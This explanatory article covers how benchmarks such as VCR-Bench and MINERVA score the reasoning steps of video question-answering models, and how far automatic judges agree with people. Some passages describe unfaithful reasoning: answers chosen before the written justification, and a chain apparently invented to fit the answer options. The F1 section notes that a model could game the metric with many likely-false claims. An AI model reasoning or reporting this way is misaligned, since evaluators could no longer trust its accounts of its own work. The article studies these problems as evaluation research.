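# Scoring the reasoning steps of AI models that answer questions about videos and sets of images

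## Why score the steps as well as the answer?

In video question answering, a model answers a question about a recording, either in free text or by choosing from listed options. The models used are vision-language models, which turn pictures into a form that a language model can process together with the question. Most of them receive a video as a series of still frames, so the task is close to answering a question about a set of separate images. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, because they were trained or prompted to. Most benchmarks report only an outcome score, which is the share of final answers that are correct. Since 2025, a number of benchmarks have also scored the chain of thought, claim by claim.

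An outcome score can give full marks to a response whose reasoning is wrong. In an example from *VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,034 questions about videos, the task is to count the news anchors in a news report. There are two: a man who introduces a story about a fire at a company called EnableUtah, and a woman who appears in the studio at about 2:10. Everyone in between is a reporter or an interviewee. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from early 2025, correctly described the man at the desk. It then wrote that a man in a blue suit, speaking in a warehouse, "could be another news anchor reporting live from the field", and that no other scene showed an anchor. It counted two and picked the right option only because mistaking the man in the warehouse for an anchor made up for missing the woman in the studio.

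A step is one separable claim or inference in a chain of thought. "A man in a suit sits at a desk" is a perception step, because it reports something seen or heard in the footage. "So there are two anchors" is a reasoning step, because it draws a conclusion from earlier steps or from background knowledge. The news-anchor response added correctly and went wrong only in perception. Similarly, *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) describes many faulty chains about videos as logically flawless arguments built on visual details the model invented.

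A process score is any score that a grader gives to the steps rather than the final answer. Graders usually judge a chain of steps by comparing it with a reference chain, a list of steps written or checked by people. A good reference chain is short. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), a benchmark of long videos in several languages, instructs annotators to list only steps that a person would need to reach the answer. If the question is how many dogs appear in a video, for example, annotators should leave out a step that describes the opening title.

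*Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) compares the reasoning steps and answers of one open-weight model, InternVL3.5-8B, on single images. The model answered correctly 51.1% of the time when the image supported every spatial claim in its reasoning chain, and 34.4% of the time when the image contradicted at least one. False steps went with worse answers, but scoring answers alone would still pass about a third of the flawed chains and fail nearly half of the chains with no false spatial claim.

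### Truth, grounding and faithfulness

A reasoning step can be true of the footage, it can point to the evidence that supports it (grounding), and the answer can depend on it (faithfulness). Papers often conflate these three properties, and a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose two models are asked what the cook in a video adds right after the onions. The onions go into the pan at 3:00, garlic follows at 3:10, and the cook adds more garlic at 7:30. The first model writes "At 7:30 the cook adds garlic" and answers "garlic". The step is true and the answer is right, but what happens at 7:30 doesn't show what followed the onions. The model may have ignored the step and guessed, since garlic follows onions in so many recipes. The second model writes "At 3:10 the cook adds ginger" and answers "ginger". This step points to the right moment, and the model probably based its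 answer on it, but the step is false because the cook added garlic.

Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for still images, uses it for the accuracy of the steps, which is truth. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026), which tests models on streaming video, has an "answer faithfulness" score for whether the answer can be derived from the written reasoning. This measures consistency between chain and answer, a weaker property than dependence, which requires that the answer actually come from the chain. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) shows a model whose reasoning concludes "lamp" but whose answer is "box". This mismatch is good evidence that the answer did not come from the chain. Agreement is much weaker evidence that it did, because the model could have chosen the answer first and then written reasoning to justify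 it.

A reader can check truth and grounding by comparing the chain with the footage, but testing faithfulness requires changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes with it. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open-weight models that reason about single images. They started each model's reasoning with one false sentence about the image, such as the wrong colour for a wall, and let the model continue with the image still available. They counted only questions that the model got right both with no inserted sentence and with a true one. The models gave the answer implied by the false sentence 46.0% of the time on photographs of everyday scenes, 19.8% on charts and 14.3% on pages of mathematics. With a neutral opening sentence, 94% of the answers on everyday scenes remained correct, so inserting a sentence did little harm by itself.

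One false perception step can therefore be enough to make an answer wrong, even when the model can identify the step as wrong. This evidence is limited because Lyu and colleagues wrote the false sentence themselves, and a model might rely less, or more, on steps it generates.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested a model's own written reasoning steps on text-only puzzles that require two to six lookups in a row. They replaced the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) at the words of one step with those from a run in which that step named something else. If the answer depends on the step, it should switch to the one that the substituted step implies. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it did so in 76.9% of cases. The more common test, which edits the words of the step and lets the model continue, gave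 88.2% on the same puzzles, so it probably overstates how much the answers depend on the steps. The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8% on the stricter test. These percentages may not hold for video, where a model can also consult the footage.

In a cruder experiment on video, Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, asked two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to write at least five numbered steps before answering multiple-choice questions from Video-MME, a widely used video benchmark. When they swapped in a different video, the steps changed almost completely and so did 60% to 67% of the answers. The models were clearly describing what they had been shown, but writing the steps did not make their answers better. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 59.1% with direct answers to 53.3% or 51.8%, depending on how strictly the researchers extracted the chosen letter from the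 response. The larger model's accuracy fell by 2.3 or 5.3 points, but the drop became a small gain when they excluded responses from which the stricter rule could not extract a letter. So the steps can depend on the video without helping the model answer the question, at least in this one model family with 16 frames per video.

### What video and image sets add

A grader can check every perception step about a single image against that image, but the evidence in a video is spread over time. Answering the news-anchor question requires the opening of the report, the studio shot at 2:10, and everything between them, because "nobody else is an anchor" is a claim about the whole stretch. The model also has to specify which moment each step describes. "The man is wearing a blue suit" is correct for the warehouse scene but may be wrong for the studio, so a grader can't mark it without knowing which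 moment it refers to. Similarly, with a set of images, a model can describe a detail accurately but attribute it to the wrong photograph, or match up the wrong objects across two photographs, which is a cross-image reference error.

The model also never receives some of the footage. Processing video takes a lot of computation, so software picks out some frames and discards the rest. Qi and colleagues supplied 64 timestamped frames to models that could not take video directly. If the frames are evenly spaced, the gap between them is the length of the video divided by the number of frames. The model therefore gets one frame about every 9.4 seconds from a 10-minute video (600/64) and one every 90 seconds from a 1.6-hour video (5,760/64). If an event is shorter than the gap and could start at any time, its chance of appearing in a frame is its duration divided by the gap. A three-second gesture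 has about a 32% chance of appearing in a frame from the shorter video and a 3% chance in the longer one.

Newer models can take more frames, although researchers often cap the number to reduce computation. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising specialised actions, lists the settings its researchers used for several recent models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the settings its developers used in their own tests, and Google's *Video understanding* guide for developers gives Gemini's default. The table shows the gap between frames under each setting, assuming the frames are evenly spaced.

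| Setting | Gap in a 10-minute video | Gap in a 1.6-hour video |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 in *VideoNet*: at most 48 frames | 12.5 s | 120 s |
| Models without video input in *VCR-Bench*: 64 frames | 9.4 s | 90 s |
| GPT-5.4 in *VideoNet*: one frame per second, at most 256 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s |
| Qwen3-VL in its developers' tests: two frames per second, at most 2,048 | 0.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Gemini by default: one frame per second | 1 s | 1 s |

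Very brief events can fall between sampled frames even when the gap is short. In *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) inserted images for less than a second into 8,000 short videos. Sampling one frame every two seconds caught the inserted image in 12.9% of the videos, while a method that looks for unusual frames caught it in 84.7%. When they asked the same model, with the same prompt, what the image had shown, its accuracy was 30.8% with the evenly spaced frames and 65.3% with the better-chosen ones. A benchmark that ignored the sampling would therefore have counted errors caused by missing frames against the model.

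Missing frames are only part of the problem. For *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of momentary events, two people reviewed the frames that open-weight models received for 300 questions, at eight frames per second. They judged the frames sufficient for 278 to 291 of the questions, depending on the model, but the models answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those questions correctly. Sending more frames helps unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then fell to 36.6% at sixteen. In *VideoOdyssey* (2026), whose videos average 109 minutes, doubling the budget from 64 to 128 frames barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, at 50.4% against 51.1%. At that average length, 128 frames is still only one every 51 seconds.

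A perception step can be false because the model misread a frame, or because it had no relevant frame to read and guessed. A grader can't tell which happened from the final answer alone, but might be able to with the reasoning chain, the times mentioned in it and a list of the frames supplied.

It is becoming harder to assume that graders will have that list. In September 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced a mode in which the model decides which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 7% and up to 88% fewer tokens (the units of input that a model processes). The mode should help with brief events because the model can go back and look at a few seconds more closely. But two runs on the same question may now use different footage, so a grader needs to know what the model loaded in each.

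### Earlier work on still images

Most of the method comes from two benchmarks from early 2025. Jiang and colleagues define key steps as those a solver must take to reach the correct answer. GPT-4o drafted solutions, and annotators reduced them to 3,865 short steps, listing every method where a problem had more than one. A judge model, also GPT-4o, then checked how many key steps appeared in a response and how many of the response's own steps were accurate.

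In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead had people mark the steps directly. Their VisualProcessBench contains 2,866 solutions written by AI models, mostly to mathematics problems with a figure. Annotators labelled 26,950 steps in these solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. Earlier benchmarks of this kind required finding only the first error, but Wang and colleagues had every error marked because newer models sometimes correct a mistake in a later step. *Grounding the Score* (2026) reuses the labels and sorts the incorrect steps by cause, separating misread images from faulty logic, wrong calculations and wrong background facts.

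Key-step matching can score any new model's output, but it depends on the annotators having thought of every reasonable route to the answer. Direct labels don't need such a list, but they apply only to the solutions that were labeled, so a new model's reasoning chains need new labels. Neither method checked when events happened, and adding that check was the first change needed for video.

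## How is a video chain of thought compared with annotated steps?

Qi and colleagues made that change in VCR-Bench, released in April 2025, by adding times to the reference chains. They took 859 videos from existing benchmarks. Nearly half are no longer than a minute, and about a sixth are longer than five minutes. About half of the 1,034 questions are multiple choice. Google's Gemini 2.0 drafted a reference chain for each question, and people checked and corrected it. The chains contain 4,078 steps in total, of which 68.4% are perception steps and the rest are reasoning steps. Each question has 3.9 steps on average and at most 12.

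Having a Gemini model draft the chains could favour Gemini models, because a response that divides the problem in the same way is easier to match. The results show no obvious sign of this, since Gemini 2.0 Flash came second on both steps and answers.

The questions cover seven tasks in roughly equal numbers. The table gives the best accuracy any of the 19 tested models reached on each task. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model from 2024.

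| Task | Questions | What the model must do | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental temporal reasoning | 159 | Work out the order of events | 66.7% (o1) |
| Temporal counting | 161 | Count events, actions or objects | 52.2% (o1) |
| Temporal grounding | 143 | Give the start and end of an event | 62.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Knowledge reasoning | 153 | Apply specialist knowledge to what the video shows | 74.3% (o1) |
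| Temporal-spatial reasoning | 135 | Follow where people are and how they move | 61.0% (o1) |
| Plot analysis | 139 | Explain why something happens in a story | 60.2% (o1) |
| Temporal-spatial grounding | 144 | Give the coordinates of a box around an object at a given moment | 4.2% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The questions depend on the video. When Qi and colleagues gave five of the models only the question text, the models answered between 7.2% and 13.8% of the questions correctly. With a single frame, the range was 11.3% to 25.2%.

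### From a response to an F1 score

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, grades each response in two passes, working from the text of the question, the correct answer, the response and the reference chain. In one pass, it marks each reference step as matched or unmatched. A step is matched only if the response contains the same content with the right time, the right people or objects, and consistent logic. In the other pass, it splits the response into steps, classifies each as perception or reasoning, and labels it correct, incorrect or irrelevant.

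Three numbers follow from these labels:

- Recall = matched reference steps / all reference steps
- Precision = correct steps / (correct steps + incorrect steps)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall measures how much of the reference chain the response covers, and precision measures the share of the response's gradable steps that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is closer to the lower one. Qi and colleagues call F1 the CoT score and also calculate it separately for perception steps and reasoning steps.

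One question is how many explosions occur in a video. The reference chain has three steps: an explosion at a construction site at 1:17, another at 7:29 when the protagonist blows up some gas canisters, and the conclusion that there are two. The model o1 reported explosions at 66, 75 and 452 seconds and concluded that there were three. GPT-4o matched the explosion at 75 seconds to the reference step at 1:17, and the one at 452 seconds to the step at 7:29. It marked the explosion at 66 seconds as incorrect because the time was more than three seconds off, and also rejected the conclusion. So recall was 2/3 and precision was 2/4, even though the final answer was wrong.

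Irrelevant steps don't affect the score. Suppose a reference chain has four steps, and a response has two correct steps that match two of them, one incorrect step and two irrelevant ones. Recall is 2/4 = 0.50, precision is 2/3 = 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. If the model adds ten more claims that can't be confirmed or refuted from the reference chain, and GPT-4o labels them all irrelevant, F1 is still 0.57.

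### Steps that the reference chain does not mention

It is hard to predict which label a step will get if the annotators never mentioned it, because it fits the definitions of both "incorrect" and "irrelevant." Qi and colleagues define a step as incorrect if it "does not match or contradicts" the reference chain, and as irrelevant if it does not appear in the reference chain or if the chain isn't enough to tell whether it is correct.

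Under its prompt, GPT-4o should also count an unmatched step as a match if the step is logically valid, helps to solve the problem, and contradicts neither the reference chain nor the correct answer. A plausible but made-up step could pass this test. In the example with four reference steps, F1 is 0.57 if GPT-4o ignores the two unmatched steps, 0.44 if it labels them incorrect, and 0.62 if it accepts them as matches.

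Some graded examples that Qi and colleagues published show the labels shifting in this way. One question asks how the rabbits in a cartoon defeat their enemies, and the correct answer is that a companion helps. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote that the rabbit picks up a wooden stick and uses it as a weapon. GPT-4o marked this step wrong because the reference chain does not mention a wooden stick. It also rejected the statement that a large robot attacks the rabbit, because the reference chain mentions only "the enemy". The response scored 0 out of 5 for precision. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did get the answer wrong and may well have invented the stick, but the stick's absence from the reference chain does not show that it was invented.

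In another example, the task is to find when a basketball player makes several baskets. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answer began with three steps that described what to do, such as looking for moments when the player shoots. GPT-4o labelled all three as correct reasoning steps, which raised precision from 2/5 to 5/8 and F1 from 0.39 to 0.47. But when a Gemini model's answer about a running race began with a similar step, to watch the video carefully, GPT-4o labelled it redundant and left it out.

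*Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* is stricter. Its judge counts the specific factual claims a response makes about the video and treats any that the reference evidence does not support as hallucinations. Adding unverifiable detail therefore makes the score worse, but so does mentioning a true detail that the annotators left out, and good reference chains leave out most of what is in a video. With text-only grading, a benchmark must either let some invented details through or penalise some accurate observations.

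### How the length of a response affects F1

If each correct step matches a different reference step, F1 simplifies to 2C / (C + W + N), where C is the number of correct steps, W the number of incorrect steps and N the number of reference steps. Suppose again that N is 4. A response that gives only the right answer matches only the concluding reference step, so its F1 is 2 / (1 + 0 + 4) = 0.40. A response that gets the first three steps right and then draws the wrong conclusion scores 6 / (3 + 1 + 4) = 0.75. The first response scores little more than half as much as the second, even though it has the right answer and no errors.

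Under the simplified formula, guessing can also raise the score. An extra step adds one to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, and two to the numerator if it is right, so the expected F1 rises whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A response with an F1 of 0.57 would gain, on average, from adding any claim with a better than 29% chance of matching another reference step. A model trained to maximise this score would learn to include many claims that are probably false.

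### What the 19 models scored

Qi and colleagues report the highest F1, 62.8 out of 100, for o1, which also had the highest accuracy. Most of the open-weight models had an F1 below 40. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 56.9 | 70.1 | 62.8 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0 | 62.1 | 57.7 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 46.9% |
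| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.5 | 53.8 | 50.5 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.4 | 44.6 | 38.2 | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 23.2 | 60.6 | 33.6 | 36.6% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 12.6 | 66.0 | 21.2 | 33.0% |

All 19 models had higher precision than recall, so Qi and colleagues conclude that models omit reference steps more often than they write incorrect ones. That is true of what the models wrote, but a model can notice something without writing it down. LLaVA-Video-7B, for example, typically wrote only one or two steps.

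The same caution applies to Qi and colleagues' inference that the main bottleneck is extracting information from the video. F1 averaged 33.5 for perception steps and 42.5 for reasoning steps, but the gap comes from recall. Among the five closed models, which wrote fairly full chains, recall averaged 50.1 for perception and 56.6 for reasoning, while precision was higher for perception (62.7 against 58.0). What these models reported seeing was therefore right slightly more often than what they concluded. Five of the 19 models, including GPT-4o and both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, had a higher F1 for perception than for reasoning.

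The gap between reasoning and perception scores is widest for terse models, partly because the final answer counts as a reasoning step. A response that gives only a correct answer gets some credit for reasoning and none for perception. InternVideo2.5 scored 36.6 on reasoning and 12.9 on perception, with a perception recall of 6.9 and precision of 98.4. Precision figures like that one probably don't mean much, because the formula divides zero by zero when a response has no perception steps, and Qi and colleagues do not specify what score such a response gets. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered 4.9% of the questions correctly and still had a perception precision of 86.4.

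No model got more than 4.2% of the temporal-spatial grounding questions right, and o1 got none. To be correct, a model's box must overlap the annotated box by at least half of the total area the two cover, so a model can identify the right object and still fail. When asked to locate what a man is afraid of being bitten by, a Gemini model correctly chose the snake, but its box had an overlap of only 0.36. Other boxes were far from the object. The format could explain some of the failures, because answers must be in pixel coordinates and a model that receives resized frames may not know the original dimensions. Most of these questions are about short videos and lower the scores for them, which partly explains why most models did better on videos of one to five minutes than on shorter ones.

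### Does writing out the steps improve the answer?

Qi and colleagues also had five models answer without a chain of thought. Writing out steps raised accuracy from 44.8% to 51.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 39.6% to 41.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 46.3% to 46.9% for GPT-4o. It lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 37.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 35.4% to 30.9% for InternVL2.5-78B. They conclude that only models with strong enough reasoning benefit, although the gains for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are small.

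Other tests have also found that models can do worse when they reason before answering. *ReWatch-R1* (2025), which trains a model to reason about videos, reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 36.75% accuracy on VCR-Bench when answering directly and 34.72% when reasoning first. Fan and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-VL family also scored lower with reasoning on a different benchmark. On still images, Jiang and colleagues found that prompting for a chain of thought often made models worse at tasks that depend mainly on perception.

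Newer models show the same pattern. *VidNum* (2026), a benchmark of numerical questions about videos, reports that a chain of thought raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 54.63% to 57.63% but lowered that of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from 32.33% to 27.87%. The smallest model in that family, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, fell from 32.05% to 14.40%. Some of these losses may come from formatting, because the benchmark marks an answer wrong if its software can't read it, and a long response gives a small model more chances to break the required format. Model size doesn't fully explain the results either. Among the Qwen3-VL versions that the developers trained to reason, the 2B model improved from 20.91% to 24.08%, while the 4B model fell from 29.22% to 19.79%.

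### Does the correlation with accuracy validate the score?

Across the 19 models, the correlation between F1 and answer accuracy is 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound than it looks, though Qi and colleagues take it as confirmation.

InternVideo2.5 answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its precision was much higher, at 66.0 against 44.6. But its recall was so low that its F1 was only 21.2, compared with 38.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qi and colleagues attribute cases like this to poor instruction-following, since the prompt asked every model for a step-by-step solution and some gave short answers anyway. Penalising short answers is reasonable if users need to see the reasoning, but the higher F1 doesn't show that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned better.

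The high correlation also depends on comparing very different models. The closed models scored high on both measures, while mPLUG-Owl3 and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision got fewer than 8% of the answers right and had the two lowest F1 scores. Among the 12 open-weight models in between, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.36, and it drops to about 0.10 without Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Among the five closed models, it is 0.99. F1 may therefore track accuracy well when models write similarly full chains, but five models are too few to be confident of that.

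The metric itself also creates some of the correlation, because the last step of a reference chain usually states the answer, as in the explosion example. A correct answer therefore tends to match at least one reference step, and a wrong answer tends to add an incorrect step. With about four reference steps per question, this affects F1 substantially. A fairer test would remove the concluding step from both chains and check whether the remaining steps still predicted the answer.

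*Reinforcing Structured Chain-of-Thought for Video Understanding* (2026) compares the right and wrong answers of a single model, which avoids comparing verbose models with terse ones. It measures how similar the generated chains are to reference chains, both in shared sequences of words and in the meaning of the sentences. By both measures, chains that ended in a correct answer were closer to the reference. This supports the idea that good steps and good answers go together. However, similarity of wording is a crude measure of whether a step is true, and a chain that includes the right answer will look more like the reference for that reason alone.

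### Scores for later models

Step scores on VCR-Bench appear to have been published only for the original 19 models. Qi and colleagues' online leaderboard lists only those models and ranks them by answer accuracy. Researchers who have since tested new models on the benchmark tend to report only accuracy. *ReWatch-R1* reports 40.43% for its trained 7B model, using 192 frames per video. *Conan* (2025), which trains a model to retrieve frames as it reasons, reports scores on the multiple-choice questions alone, with 51.0% for its 7B model and 54.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had scored 46.9% on the full set, so these figures can't be ranked together.

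One reason may be cost, since a judge model must read every response twice to score its steps, whereas a simple program can check a multiple-choice answer. Step scores, the benchmark's distinctive measurement, are missing for the models that people now use.

Another benchmark, *Video-MME-Logical* (2026), has a subset of questions that tests whether a model can report the intermediate states of a logical process in a video, not just its outcome. GPT-5.4 scored 17.4% on this subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.8%, and the best open-weight model, a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, 3.6%. People scored 96.1%. The models ranked differently by final answers on some easy tasks, so the one with more accurate steps did not always have more correct answers. On easy questions about states, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right final answer 14.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 8.8%.

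## Where do video models' chains go wrong, and can an automatic judge tell?

VCR-Bench separates perception steps from reasoning steps, but a perception step can be wrong because the model misread the right moment or because it looked at the wrong one. In *MINERVA*, Nagrani, Menon and colleagues (2025) graded these two mistakes separately and checked an automatic judge's grades against people's.

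MINERVA is a benchmark from Google DeepMind with 1,515 questions about 223 videos. The videos average 12 minutes, and the longest is 100 minutes. Each question has five answer options and requires at least two skills, such as counting and reading on-screen text. People wrote all the questions, options and reference chains, whereas Gemini drafted the chains for VCR-Bench. The reference chains average 92 words and four timestamps. They are continuous prose, so graders score a response's chain as a whole instead of labelling each step.

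Language models given only the question and the options scored between 18.9% and 23.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. With a transcript of the speech, they scored at most 29.2%. These scores are low partly because Nagrani and colleagues used models of this kind to find and remove questions that could be answered from text alone.

### Four kinds of error

Nagrani and colleagues read chains from a range of models and sorted the errors into four categories, which became the criteria for grading. The table gives an example of each category from Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

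| Criterion | What the grader asks | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal localization | Does the chain give a time range for each piece of information, and are the times right? | Placing an announcement at about 3:04 when it came at 2:15 |
| Perceptual correctness | Did the model see, hear and read the relevant information accurately? | Reading a basketball score as 60–60 when it was 62–60 |
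| Logical reasoning | Do the conclusions follow from what the model reported, even if the report was wrong? | Deciding that a man in a cage is called Ryan because another character says that name |
| Completeness | Does the chain include every necessary step? | Giving the sum of the numbers on some board-game tiles without listing the numbers |

For each criterion, a grader gives 0 if the chain doesn't meet it at all, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it fully does. Nagrani and colleagues rescale these grades to between 0 and 1. They chose three points because both people and models found finer scales hard to apply consistently. But a chain with one wrong detail out of eight can get the same grade as a chain with seven wrong. The criteria are also broad. Perceptual correctness, for example, covers recognising objects, actions and events as well as following speech and reading on-screen text.

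The temporal criterion covers both wrong times and missing times. In one worked example from the judge's prompt, a chain about passes in a hockey game gets full marks on the other three criteria but 0 for timing because it doesn't mention any times.

In one case, a model reached the right answer with a chain that it must have at least partly invented. The question was how many cars drive past outside while a man in a navy sweater vest first speaks. He first speaks from 0:05 to 0:48, and 11 cars pass. The model's chain had him start speaking at around 7:15 and reported 11 cars from then on. That is about seven minutes too late, so the model probably took the number from the answer options.

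### How people graded the chains

Nagrani and colleagues sampled 200 questions, took two chains for each from Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, and had human raters grade the 400 chains with the rubric. The average scores were 0.440 for temporal localization, 0.625 for perceptual correctness, 0.725 for completeness and 0.770 for logical reasoning. Nagrani and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at the parts that involve the video, and less at logic.

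The raters had the reference chains, so they didn't need to watch each video. This made grading faster, but it made the human grades depend partly on what the annotators wrote. Nagrani and colleagues don't report how often two raters gave the same chain the same grade, so it isn't clear how closely an automatic judge could be expected to agree with the raters.

### How the judge compared with people

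The automatic judge, MiRA (MINERVA Reasoning Assessment), is a language model given the rubric in its prompt. In this test, the model was Gemini 2.0 Pro. Nagrani and colleagues tried reference-based grading, in which the judge also sees the reference chain, and reference-free grading, in which it doesn't. The table shows the average grades and the correlation (r) between the judge's grades and the human ones.

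| Criterion | People | Judge with reference | r with reference | Judge without reference | r without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.440 | 0.434 | 0.79 | 0.711 | 0.56 |
| Perceptual | 0.625 | 0.484 | 0.59 | 0.684 | 0.45 |
| Logical | 0.770 | 0.848 | 0.17 | 0.920 | 0.21 |
| Completeness | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.24 | 0.871 | 0.07 |

With a reference, the judge graded completeness about as generously as people did, with an average only 0.023 higher. But it mostly didn't give the high grades to the same chains, and the correlation between its grades and theirs was just 0.24.

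Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of grades that the other accounts for. When the judge has a reference, its grades account for about 62% of the variation in human grades for timing, 35% for perception, 6% for completeness and 3% for logic. So the timing grades are fairly informative even for a single chain, but the perception grades are too noisy to tell whether a single chain is right.

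Perceptual grades are more useful when averaged over many chains, because random disagreements mostly cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, and the judge graded perception 0.14 lower than people did. The bias matters less when comparing two models, if it is the same for both. This is an assumption, because Nagrani and colleagues don't report the bias for each model, and it is less safe for models that write in a very different style from the three they tested.

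The judge's grades for logic aren't usable even as averages, because they correlate so weakly with people's grades for the same chains. The reference made no real difference. With 400 chains, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction, so 0.17 and 0.21 are effectively the same. Nagrani and colleagues suggest that a reference doesn't help because logic concerns whether a chain is coherent in itself, and a coherent chain can look very different from the reference. Another likely reason is that people gave most chains high grades for logic, which leaves little variation for the judge to match.

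The worked examples in the prompt may also confuse the judge about the logical criterion, because two of them score logic by whether the answer is correct. One response says only that a building has five hearts, when it has nine. It gets 0 for logic, although under the rubric graders should ignore whether the model's observations are correct. Another response gives a correct answer with no reasoning and gets 2. The examples can't be the main cause of the low correlation, however, because the judge did no better with the reference-free prompt, which omits them.

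### What the reference changes

Without a reference, the judge gave the chains an average timing score of 0.711, while people gave them 0.440. The published prompt is text only, and the reference-free version appears to be the same prompt without the reference chain and worked examples. If so, the judge couldn't check times against the video, only whether the chain gave times and whether they looked plausible. This would explain why it overrated timing so much but still reached a correlation of 0.56, since it didn't need a reference to detect chains with no times.

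The comparison therefore provides little evidence about reference-free judges that can watch the video. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the judge without the reference also lacked the worked examples. Some of the improvement from 0.56 to 0.79 may come from those examples, which show the judge how to apply the scale.

Nagrani and colleagues chose text-only grading partly because it costs less. *Active Video Perception* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of one frame for Gemini as 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 at medium. At one frame per second, a 12-minute video comes to about 48,000 or 186,000 tokens. A 92-word reference chain is about 120 tokens, although the instructions and examples in the prompt add more.

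The saving has the same drawback as on VCR-Bench, because the judge can't confirm a true observation that the annotators left out. For example, one MINERVA question asks how many women are in the front row of an audience. The reference chain lists four times when the camera shows the audience and says that there are five women. In *VLX-VR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that can return to parts of a video as it reasons. The model reported seven seats, with four women, two men and one person whose face was outside the frame. It left that person out and answered four. A text-only judge can detect that this answer doesn't match the reference, but it can't check whether the description of the seventh person is accurate.

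This limitation could be one reason the judge graded perception more harshly than people did. The raters also had the reference chain, but they could open the video when a chain included something the reference didn't.

### When a valid chain looks different from the reference

Nagrani and colleagues argue that a single reference chain is enough for most of their questions, because any valid chain has to find the same moments and extract the same information. But An, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentVidBench* that MiRA marked down valid chains that identified moments by frame number instead of by minutes and seconds. They were grading AI agents, which choose for themselves which parts of a video to inspect.

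An and colleagues replaced reference chains with "milestones", which describe the evidence a model needs but not how to find it. For example, a note to check the moments at 2:49, 2:50, 3:36 and 3:51 becomes an instruction to identify all the moments that show the target action. Across their 100 questions, 85 of the human explanations contained details tied to one approach, such as timestamps, compared with only one set of milestones.

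An and colleagues then compared the judge's grades when it used milestones with its grades when it used the original explanations. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across five criteria and averaged 0.76. They take this as evidence that milestones preserve the important information. The result also shows that rewriting the reference can change the grades considerably, since the average correlation leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

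Milestones are fairer to agents, but they make timing harder to check. MiRA's temporal grades were its most reliable, and they depend on times in the reference. If a chain describes the right event but places it at the wrong moment, a judge given a milestone without a time may miss the error.

### Agreement between judges and between people

Some benchmarks test a judge by comparing it with other judges. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark of long answers to questions about films, used three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6, to check whether answers asserted, contradicted or omitted particular claims. Across 27,875 verdicts, each pair of judges had a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

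When judges agree closely, the results don't depend much on which one a researcher picks. People might still disagree with the judges, which could all make the same mistake, such as treating a detail as false because the reference doesn't mention it. Checking whether an answer contains a given claim is also easier than grading the logic of a whole chain.

In *Minerva-Ego*, Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues (2026) used the MINERVA rubric to grade four models' chains on 1,160 questions about first-person videos filmed in kitchens. They graded the chains with Gemini 2.5 Pro and again with GPT-5, and both judges ranked the models in the same order. This agreement is useful because a Gemini judge might have favoured the two Gemini models, but it again compares the judges only with each other.

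A judge's correlation with people is easier to interpret alongside how well people agree with each other. For *CineMME* (2026), another benchmark of video understanding, two experts graded 110 open-ended answers from 0 to 10, and their grades had a correlation of 0.75. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the two experts, but averaging removes some of the noise in individual grades. Its correlations with the individual experts were 0.75 and 0.66, so it agreed with one about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but less well with the other.

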